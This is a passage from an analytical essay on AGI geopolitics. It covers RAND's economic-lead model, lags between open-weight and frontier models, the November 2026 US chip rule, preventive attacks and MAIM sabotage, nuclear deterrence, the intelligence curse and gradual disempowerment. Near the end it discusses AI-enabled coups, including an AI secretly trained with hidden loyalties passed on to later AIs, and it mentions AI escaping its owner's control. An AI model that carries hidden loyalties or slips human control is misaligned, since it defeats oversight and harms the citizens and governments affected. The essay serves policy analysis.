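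Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, either their own or the leader's, and that AI would speed up copying as well as invention. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind the leader's might be far too weak to keep up. Davidson agreed this was plausible if software improved as fast as in *AI 2027*, but expected the followers to catch up once software approached its limits. The leader would therefore have to control most of the world's useful machinery by then. Companies like ASML might not help, since they could wait a few months and deal with someone else.

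Much of this depends on computing power. Kokotajlo withdrew one version of the Israeli example, in which the US had more than ten times as many chips, because the US would then catch up quickly.

A company would have one advantage over a country, since it could easily refuse sales that helped its rivals. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the monopoly lasted nine more months, the company would have to double its machines every month to overtake the rest of the world, which would bring it to $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that machines would take about a year to double just after AGI, so the company would end up with less than $2 trillion. Davidson later decided that the calculation should start after the software explosion, when AI would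 be better at designing machines. That makes the company's success more likely, though Davidson still considers it improbable. The company's own government would also have strong reasons to intervene.

### RAND's model

The disagreement is mostly about whether a country's lead grows faster than rivals can shrink it by copying. Sytsma (2026) expresses this question in equations in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND. A decisive economic advantage is a self-reinforcing economic lead that leaves rivals further and further behind. It can arise from a modest head start, and it doesn't imply that the leader can make others obey.

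The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs, and tracks the gaps between them:

| Gap | What it measures | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, Δx | how productive each unit of human or AI labour is | AI that improves AI, and lessons learned from using it | copying and catch-up research |
| Deployment, Δz | how much AI labour the economy uses | better technology | imitation, saturated markets and hardware shortages |
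| Hardware, Δh | chips, data centres and power | income spent on building more | the follower's own building |
| Capital, Δκ | other machines and buildings | higher income | depreciation |

The income gap, Δy, is 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz). All the gaps are logarithms, so zero means equality, 1 means the leader has about 2.7 times as much, and 4.6 means it has about 100 times as much.

Once the initial head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, two equations decide whether the gaps grow:

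change in Δx per year = λₓΔx + βΔz

change in Δz per year = ρΔx + λ_zΔz

Here λₓ is the effect of a technology gap on itself. It is positive if better AI helps the leader improve AI faster than others can copy it, and negative if copying is faster. Similarly, λ_z is the effect of a deployment gap on itself. The other two numbers link the gaps: β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ is how much use increases when technology improves.

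The gaps shrink back to zero if λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ. If either condition fails, the gaps grow. Sytsma always makes λ_z negative, so any positive λₓ breaks the second condition. Sytsma calls this case an intelligence explosion.

A lead can also grow when both λ's are negative, if the links between the gaps are strong enough. Suppose each λ is −0.2, so that either gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than the λ's product of 0.04, and the gaps close. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the gaps eventually grow by about 10% a year. Sytsma calls this a flywheel, in which using AI improves it and improved AI gets used more.

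Scarce hardware limits deployment, but it can also protect the leader. The leader earns more, builds more data centres, learns more from running AI in them, and so earns even more. With fast investment, this can widen its lead if βμ > λₓ(λ_h + μ), where μ is how strongly an income gap feeds hardware investment and λ_h is the rate at which a hardware gap changes by itself (negative if it closes). The lead can grow very slowly. With β at 0.4, μ at 0.05, λₓ at −0.1 and λ_h at −0.2, the condition holds, but the gaps grow by less than 2% a year.

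Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time picking them at random from wide ranges in which every value was equally likely. The leader's initial head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In half of the runs, investment responded quickly to higher productivity, and in the other half slowly. After 20 years the runs had ended as follows:

| Head start | Investment | Gap closing | Gap growing, under 100-fold | 100-fold income gap |
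|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. In the runs where the gap grew but stayed under 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive advantages because the lead was still growing, though few governments would consider a 30% lead decisive.

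With a 100-fold gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's annual output. Of the 2,024 runs that reached such a gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion, and those runs took an average of about 10 years to reach it. Nearly all the rest depended on reinvestment in hardware. Only two reached it through the flywheel alone, partly because growing use of AI soon ran into hardware limits.

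### Could a follower stop it?

Sytsma then tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. One, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its construction of data centres. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

With an intelligence explosion under way, the strongest denial prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12% of runs and delayed it by little more than a year in the rest. Containment prevented the gap in fewer than 1%. Without an explosion, the strongest denial worked in 93% of runs, medium denial in 68%, and the strongest containment in 19%. These last three figures come from only about 80 runs. Acting earlier also helped. Strong denial that began soon enough prevented about a quarter of the explosion-driven gaps.

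A follower could use denial only if it controlled something the leader needed. In 2026 the US leads in AI and restricts the sale of the best chips, so China has less room to use denial than the percentages suggest.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

The shares depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not a forecast that a 100-fold gap is about as likely as not. The value of λₓ could fall anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5% of that range is above zero, so 62.5% of the draws had an intelligence explosion built in before the simulation started.

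About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would therefore have included an intelligence explosion, and 1,942 of those (nearly four in five) reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so runs (about one in 18) did. Someone who gave an explosion a 10% chance and accepted everything else in the model would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13%, compared with 51% across all the runs.

Copying also affects the upper limit of 0.50. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's work on software progress and supposes that AI researchers quadruple its speed. Half of that progress counts towards the technology gap, and Sytsma assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed despite copying by others. The result is 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. If the leader kept only a twentieth, the upper limit would be about 0.1, and only about a quarter of the draws would include an explosion.

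Sytsma says the model is not a forecast and lists several simplifications. The model assumes that AGI can fully replace human workers and always does what its operators want, and that the two blocs do not trade goods. It also assumes that copying does not speed up as the gap widens, even though a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Letting copying speed up would turn some of the endlessly growing gaps into large but stable ones.

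### How fast AI spreads in 2026

The spread of today's AI gives some evidence about copying. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can run the model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long these open-weight models take to match the best closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests.

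On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 93 days behind the frontier, at a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at release, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 (130 days).

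Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports an average gap of about four months on Epoch AI's general index, and a gap of 4.4 months based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

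All of these comparisons depend on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. A company may also have a better model that it hasn't released, which would make the true lag longer.

Even so, Moonshot's lag of about three months is short by the standards of RAND's model. In Sytsma's runs λₓ is never below −0.30, so a technology gap takes at least 2.3 years to halve without help from the other links. A follower that advanced only by closing the gap at that rate would stay more than three years behind a steadily improving leader. The comparison is rough, because Moonshot would make some progress with no leader to follow. Sytsma's "technology" also covers the whole economy, and a chip factory is much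 harder to copy than the knowledge of how to build a good AI model. Still, the comparison suggests that RAND's model may understate how quickly AI software spreads.

Kokotajlo's argument is harder to test, because it concerns a time when progress is far faster. At the height of *AI 2027*, a lag of 93 days would equal about 13 years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The argument depends on whether the lag shrinks as progress speeds up, and so far it may have. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). If people could only copy at a fixed speed, faster progress at the frontier should have left the lag about the same. The drop is weak evidence about a hundredfold acceleration, since METR found progress at Anthropic only about twice as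 fast as before.

Models can also do some of the copying themselves. Epoch AI gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 security patches that had not yet reached Firefox users. The model used the patches to work out how to attack six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Davidson expects a follower's AI to take apart someone else's product, and this is a small example. But it involves software, and an AI that can analyse a patch may still need months and a well-equipped laboratory to copy a robot.

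### Chips and the November 2026 rule

AI chips are spread much less evenly across countries than good models are. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. The US has therefore added about seven times as much as China, yet its best public models are only about three months ahead of China's best open-weight one. The difference in chips could matter more after AGI, when a country with seven times as many chips could run about seven times as many AI workers of the same quality.

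Chinese companies can get around limits on buying chips by renting them in other countries' data centres. On 19 November 2026, the US brought in a rule against this. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, the rule brings remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips. BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. This surprised an outside expert quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), who had never seen BIS issue a rule that it hadn't written.

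*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

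The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies. It formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including a control on exports of model weights.

This partly matches the policy that Davidson considered the most likely way for a bloc to outgrow its rivals. The US is making it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced chips, which in RAND's terms widens the hardware gap. But the rule does little to stop the copying of methods, and it drops a control on the models themselves. Its licence requirements also apply to several countries that a US-led bloc would probably want as members.

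The coming year will give some idea of how much copying depends on chips. Existing services need their licences by mid-February 2027. If a shortage of chips is holding Chinese companies back, their models should fall further behind over the following year, unless they find other suppliers or the US grants licences freely. If the lag stays near three months despite strict enforcement, chip controls alone are unlikely to let a US-led bloc outgrow China.

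## Would rival states attack or sabotage a leader?

Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the rest leaves out the possibility that rivals would use force. They might do so if they expected the leader in AI to become militarily dominant, especially within months.

### The military argument

The best-known case for military dominance is "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Its argument starts from the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in a 100-hour ground war, even though Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a 20-to-30-year lead in weapons and sensors.

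Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do a century of military research in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years in AI would become a lead of 20 or 30 years in weapons. If the intelligence explosion were fast, even a few months' lead might be decisive, because the first superintelligences could cripple an enemy's forces by hacking them or with fairly small swarms of drones.

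The Gulf War comparison leaves out nuclear weapons and manufacturing. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition had also already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas factories would still have to build what a superintelligence designed. Dominance within months would therefore have to come mostly from hacking, against defenders whose own AI might be only slightly worse.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Only a "strategic monopoly", which would remove that fear, would give a state Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power.

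Aschenbrenner wanted the US and its allies to build a lead of about two years and then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on AI. He expected any earlier treaty to fail, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead within months. He also warned that a lead of only two months would leave no time for safety work. China's lag in public models is about three months, which is much closer to the two-month lead he warned about than to the two-year lead he wanted.

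### Why a state might act early

According to the chapter's last footnote, everyone else has a strong incentive to disable the computing clusters of the leader in this race before it pulls away for good. They have that incentive even if the leader means no harm, because it can't guarantee how it will behave once nobody can resist it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose a state wants to avoid two things, domination by a rival and a ruinous war. It believes that its rival has a chance p of gaining a decisive lead and, having gained it, a chance q of using it to dominate. An attack would remove a share s of this danger but would have a chance w of starting a ruinous war. The state's chance of staying safe is then

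1 − pq if it waits

(1 − w)(1 − (1 − s)pq) if it attacks

Here are some invented values:

| What the state believes | p | q | s | w | Safe if it waits | Safe if it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI probably won't be decisive | 10% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 98% | 89% |
| AI will probably be decisive | 80% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 60% | 72% |
| The same, but an attack would achieve little | 80% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 58% |
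| The same as the second row, but war is likely | 80% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 48% |

Only the second state attacks, and it would do so at any risk of ruinous war below 25%.

These four numbers roughly match the variables in a RAND study of preventive attack, which Clark (2025) summarises in *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, the losses the attacker would take, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one.

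The leader might itself attack, even though the state that is behind has more to fear, because a state with AGI might be able to attack more effectively and worry less about retaliation. Suppose it sees only a 20% danger from a rival's AGI, and expects an attack to remove 80% of that danger with a 5% risk of ruinous war. It then has an 80% chance of staying safe if it waits and a 91% chance if it attacks.

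Leaders' beliefs matter even if they are wrong. RAND has run exercises in which participants advise the US government after the appearance of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would favour whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Clark points out that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack.

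Past cases are some reason to think that w matters a lot. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the US considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the US and China could if their data centres were attacked.

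### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks could prevent a race for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state wouldn't try to gain a strategic monopoly because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it was finished. Rivals would have a reason to intervene because the state could dominate them if it kept control of its superintelligence, and the superintelligence might kill everyone if the state lost control.

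Rivals would begin by spying. They might then use hackers or disloyal employees to spoil training data or make chips fail more often. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. If covert sabotage didn't work, they could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect bombing would probably be unnecessary.

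They also think that no state could protect its project well enough. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise it, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

The paper presents MAIM as a description of incentives that already exist, and denies that it advocates attacks. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. To protect secrets, an AI inspector might examine a project's code and report only whether the project broke the rules. The paper's hope is that countries will eventually develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision.

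### Where deterrence could fail

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, so each side can wait for the other to attack. MAIM requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, before its rival reaches a level of AI capability that nobody can clearly identify.

A software intelligence explosion needs no new buildings, so rivals could not detect it by looking for construction in satellite photos. Even with inside access to Anthropic, METR could estimate the speed-up there only within a wide range. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states could spy on most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. But a company may not know how close it is to superintelligence, in which case spying on it would not reveal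 this either.

States would also need to know what would provoke an attack. The paper rejects AGI as a threshold because the term is too vague, and focuses on specific dangers such as fully autonomous AI research. But this automation may happen gradually. Claude came to lead much more of Anthropic's research during 2026, but there was no obvious point at which a rival would have had to act. A published list of responses would reduce misunderstandings about how a state might attack, but not about when it would do so.

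The two groups of researchers give opposite advice on protecting data centres. The RAND study recommends making them dispersed, hardened and redundant, so that an attacker would gain little by hitting any one of them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree not to harden theirs, following the model of the 1972 treaty in which the US and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation. Making data centres invulnerable would remove the temptation to attack them, but it would also leave other states unable to stop a bid for dominance.

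Protecting AI projects against hacking and sabotage but not missiles might be worse than not protecting them at all, because rivals would have only missiles left to threaten. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers that situation dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* replies mostly by pointing to the cost of burying a data centre, which is less convincing if a company spreads its training over many ordinary sites. Rivals could still threaten something other than AI, as the paper suggests, but that would be an ordinary threat of war.

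Secret sabotage can look like an accident, because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it would hide an attack. But sabotage that looks like a bug doesn't deter anyone, and a state whose training run fails by accident may blame a rival and retaliate. Open attacks avoid this confusion but carry a greater risk of escalation. The remedies Hendrycks and colleagues propose, such as using cyberattacks before missiles and keeping data centres away from cities, would limit the deaths from a first attack but wouldn't stop the victim from retaliating elsewhere.

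Other researchers prefer to make attacks less tempting. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a RAND newsletter, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the US to focus on avoiding disaster, whoever is ahead, and to toughen its AI infrastructure and prepare to counter AI-enabled forces. In the table above, tougher infrastructure would lower s for a potential attacker, and better defences would lower p for the US. Neither measure would help much against an AI that escaped its owner's control.

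### What separates the RAND and CIGI scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report, developed eight scenarios and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. They sorted the scenarios by how many actors lead the development of AGI and by who gains from it:

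| Result | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The US gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

The number of actors with AGI depends largely on how much it costs to build. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap to build, so companies, criminals and small states all get it, and governments struggle to cope. In "Cold War 2", it stays expensive, and only the US and China can keep up. "The Corked Bottle" begins with a serious AI accident that leads to a treaty with data centre inspections, which the US and China secretly evade.

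The scenarios also differ on whether AI favours attack or defence. In the scenario led by a coalition of democracies, it favours neither, so the military balance holds. In "The New '90s", AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. The US government therefore takes direct control of AI development, and other countries fall more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it.

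"The New '90s" assumes that rivals are by then too weak to challenge the US. But if one government had AI that favoured attack, its rivals would have a very strong reason to act while they still could. RAND treats war as a separate scenario, although the two scenarios could begin the same way and differ only in how early the rivals noticed the threat. RAND chose its scenarios for their potential impact and doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

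A Canadian exercise drew similar distinctions. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, gathered about 30 people in Ottawa, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who describe the results in *AI National Security Scenarios*, combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three arrangements of leading developers into 30 possible scenarios. The workshop considered five of them.

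None of the five scenarios stops at AGI, because the organisers expected superintelligence to follow almost immediately. In "Precarious Precipice", AI in 2030 is still short of AGI, but one country might suddenly learn to find another's mobile nuclear missiles. On this view, the nuclear balance could be most at risk before AGI arrives.

Two scenarios assume that people can control superintelligence, which the authors think very unlikely by 2030. In "Hypercompetition", at least two developers have it, and none is sure enough of its lead to risk trying to destroy the others. If the two are the US and China, they might settle into a stable standoff, but the danger of war is greatest early on, before the balance of power becomes clear. In "Hyperpower", a single developer uses its superintelligence to hold back everyone else. Burdette and Demelash consider this kind of attack, made to preserve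 a monopoly, relatively likely.

CIGI recommends arms control agreements and limits on AI in key military decisions. It also recommends agreed procedures for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", an idea close to MAIM.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

A nuclear power needs enough of its weapons to survive a first strike that it can hit back. AI could threaten that ability. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, hackers might disrupt the chain of command, and missile defences might shoot down any missiles launched in response. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and tiny drones sabotaging an enemy's nuclear forces from inside its territory.

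However, the attacker would need to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 300 warheads that can reach the attacker. A first strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 15, and defences that stopped 80% of those would let three through, each of which could destroy much of a city. Even if the strike destroyed 99% and the defences stopped 90% of the rest, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one warhead got through, assuming each warhead's fate was independent of the others'. The attacker couldn't rehearse the whole operation, so it would have to trust its AI's estimate of these percentages.

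The defender could respond by building more warheads, adding decoys or preparing to launch as soon as it detected an attack. These measures would help preserve deterrence, but launching on warning would make it easier for a false alarm to start a nuclear war.

The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether the greater danger is that AGI would transform the nuclear balance or that it would give more people the means to cause mass destruction.

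The threat to nuclear forces depends largely on how long the period between AGI and superintelligence lasts. Filling the oceans with sensors and building thousands of interceptors would take years at roughly today's speed of construction. If the period lasted five months, the main threat would be hacking, and large arsenals would probably still deter an attack. Over ten years, the physical threats would become more plausible, and China's arsenal would be at risk sooner than the much larger American and Russian ones.

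Confidence in nuclear deterrence would also make attacks on data centres less likely. A state that trusts its nuclear weapons has less to fear from a rival's AI, which lowers p in the table. It also knows that attacking a nuclear power could end in disaster, which raises w. If leaders lost that confidence, even mistakenly, p would rise.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026, during its conflict with the US, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks showed that data centres are vulnerable, but Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from reaching AGI. At least one American analyst has urged Washington to consider striking Chinese data centres if China comes close to reaching AGI first.

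The US has mostly tried to slow China by restricting chips, most recently with the November rule on data centres abroad. In MAIM's terms, this is milder than even covert sabotage. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement didn't cover attacks on AI projects.

China and the United States would probably guard their AI models more closely if they expected a few months' lead in today's AI to decide the balance of power. Beijing let Moonshot publish the weights of China's best open model, which American companies and the US military can now study. Washington's November rule cancelled a control on exporting model weights.

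This evidence is limited because covert sabotage would stay secret if it worked, and either government could change its mind quickly after a breakthrough. Beijing forbidding its companies to publish their best models, or either government moving AI research to guarded military sites, would be an early sign of such a change.

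## Would governments lose their hold on taxes, companies and citizens?

Even a government that is safe from foreign rivals needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in its army. AGI could weaken that need. Governments might then run short of tax revenue, or they might stay rich and lose their reasons to look after their citizens. The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues in detail that the second is a danger.

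### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff once AI can do entry-level work. Companies would then lay off existing staff, starting with the most junior, because those that kept their staff would have higher costs than their competitors. Some boards might eventually replace even the chief executive with AI. Income would go to the owners of AI, chips, land and energy instead of to workers.

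On their account, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people make them money and can remove them from power by voting or revolting. A government pays for schools partly because educated workers earn more and so pay more tax. If AI did the work, that return would disappear. Parents might still want human teachers, but most would have less money to pay for them, and the government would have less reason to fund schools.

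The model for this is the rentier state, which gets its income from a resource and so depends little on taxing its people's work. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil eventually runs out, which gives a government a reason to develop other industries. An oil state also still needs people as soldiers, police and clerks, jobs that AI could do.

Even a well-meaning government might feel forced to neglect its people, because a country that taxed its AI companies to support them could fall behind one that didn't. Drago and Laine give an ancient example of how competition shapes societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they held power. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies of infantry, and economic inequality fell. The best AI is more like bronze because it needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, although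 the open-weight models a few months behind it are closer to iron.

### What oil states show

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had natural resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year, and each was ruled by an autocrat who had taken power in the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

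The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising bought support with schools and clinics, and Oman's sultan came to power during an uprising. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but doubt that it offers much hope after AGI, when surveillance and cheap drones might let a ruler crush a revolt instead of spending to prevent one. If they are right, people in dictatorships would be in more danger after AGI than the example of oil states suggests.

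Democracies look safer. Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo get almost the same share of government revenue from natural resources, about 30% from oil in Norway and about a third from mining in Congo. Norway has saved more than $300,000 per person in a national fund, while nearly three-quarters of Congo's people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. That share is therefore a poor guide to how a government will treat its people, although Drago and Laine suggest that people will know the curse is taking hold when other governments' revenues start to look like those of resource-rich states. Congo is also a weak model for a country made rich by AI, because it has suffered decades of war and its government is poor.

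Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Other researchers doubt that there is a general resource curse. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries from before they relied on oil or minerals and found that this reliance did not usually make them more authoritarian.

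But Norwegians kept their jobs, and their government still gets most of its revenue from the rest of the economy. No established democracy has yet relied on a resource for its revenue while most of its people had no paid work.

Pensioners may be a better test of the curse. They pay little tax on work and few of them could fight, yet governments in rich democracies spend more on public pensions than on schools. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger people expect to need a pension too. If AGI put most adults out of work, most voters would depend on the government, and no party could win without them. The curse would then take hold only if elections no longer constrained governments.

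### Three ways for citizens to lose power

Elections matter because officials, judges, police and soldiers act on the results. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if AI gradually took over such jobs, people could lose control of their governments without any plot or sudden jump in AI's abilities.

Governments would adopt AI because it was cheaper, because rival states were using it, and because it wouldn't take bribes or build a following. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government has to be careful about harming the communities they come from. Replacing them with machines would remove both restraints, and surveillance might stop protests before they grew. Laws could become so complex that nobody could follow them without AI. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them,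 and what the existing laws were.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI and paying everyone an income, could make things worse. People would depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer need their taxes. How much power this gave officials would depend on how the payments were designed. Alaska has paid residents equal dividends from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians who cut the dividend face a backlash. Officials would have much more leverage if they could take benefits away from their critics.

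*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while officials and soldiers were still needed, the process could stop halfway.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Forethought's Tom Davidson and two colleagues, is about deliberate seizures of power. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government, or to stay in office illegally, needs the help of many people, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. AI could replace those helpers. A president could commission military AI that obeys only the president. A company executive could secretly train an AI to be loyal to him, and it could pass that loyalty on to later AIs, which the army and the civil service might eventually use. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and persuade.

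These arguments lead to different safeguards:

| | Intelligence curse | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Leaders gain nothing by investing in people | Institutions stop needing people and drift away from what they want | A few people use obedient AI in place of human helpers |
| Who ends up with power | Governments and the owners of AI | Perhaps no human at all | The plotters |
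| Does anyone have to intend it? | No | No | Yes |
| Safeguards | AI that makes workers more useful, strong democratic institutions | Human oversight of important decisions, agreements between countries | AI that refuses illegal orders, checks for hidden loyalties, shared access to the best AI |

In *AI 2027*, five months pass between AGI and superintelligence, and only a coup would easily fit into that time. The other two processes depend on companies and ministries reorganising, which usually takes years. They could also make a later coup easier, because a government that had automated its army for ordinary reasons would have fewer soldiers who could refuse to take part.

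### How far tax revenue could fall

To see how automation could affect taxes, suppose a country's output is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The government takes 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income. AI then doubles output but cuts labour income to 20.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Labour income | 60 | 20 |
| Capital income | 40 | 180 |
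| Tax on labour, at 30% | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on capital, at 15% | 6 | 27 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 33 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 16.5% |

The government can buy more than before, but its share of the economy has shrunk by almost a third. To get back to 24% of output, it would have to raise the tax on capital income from 15% to about 23%.

Workers have lost 28 in take-home pay. To replace all of that and keep its other spending at 24, the government would need revenue of 52. This would take a tax of about 26% on capital income, a lower rate than workers paid before. Owners of capital would still keep 134 after tax, compared with 34 at the start. So an economy that doubled in size could support everyone at ordinary tax rates, if the government could collect the money and chose to spend it this way.

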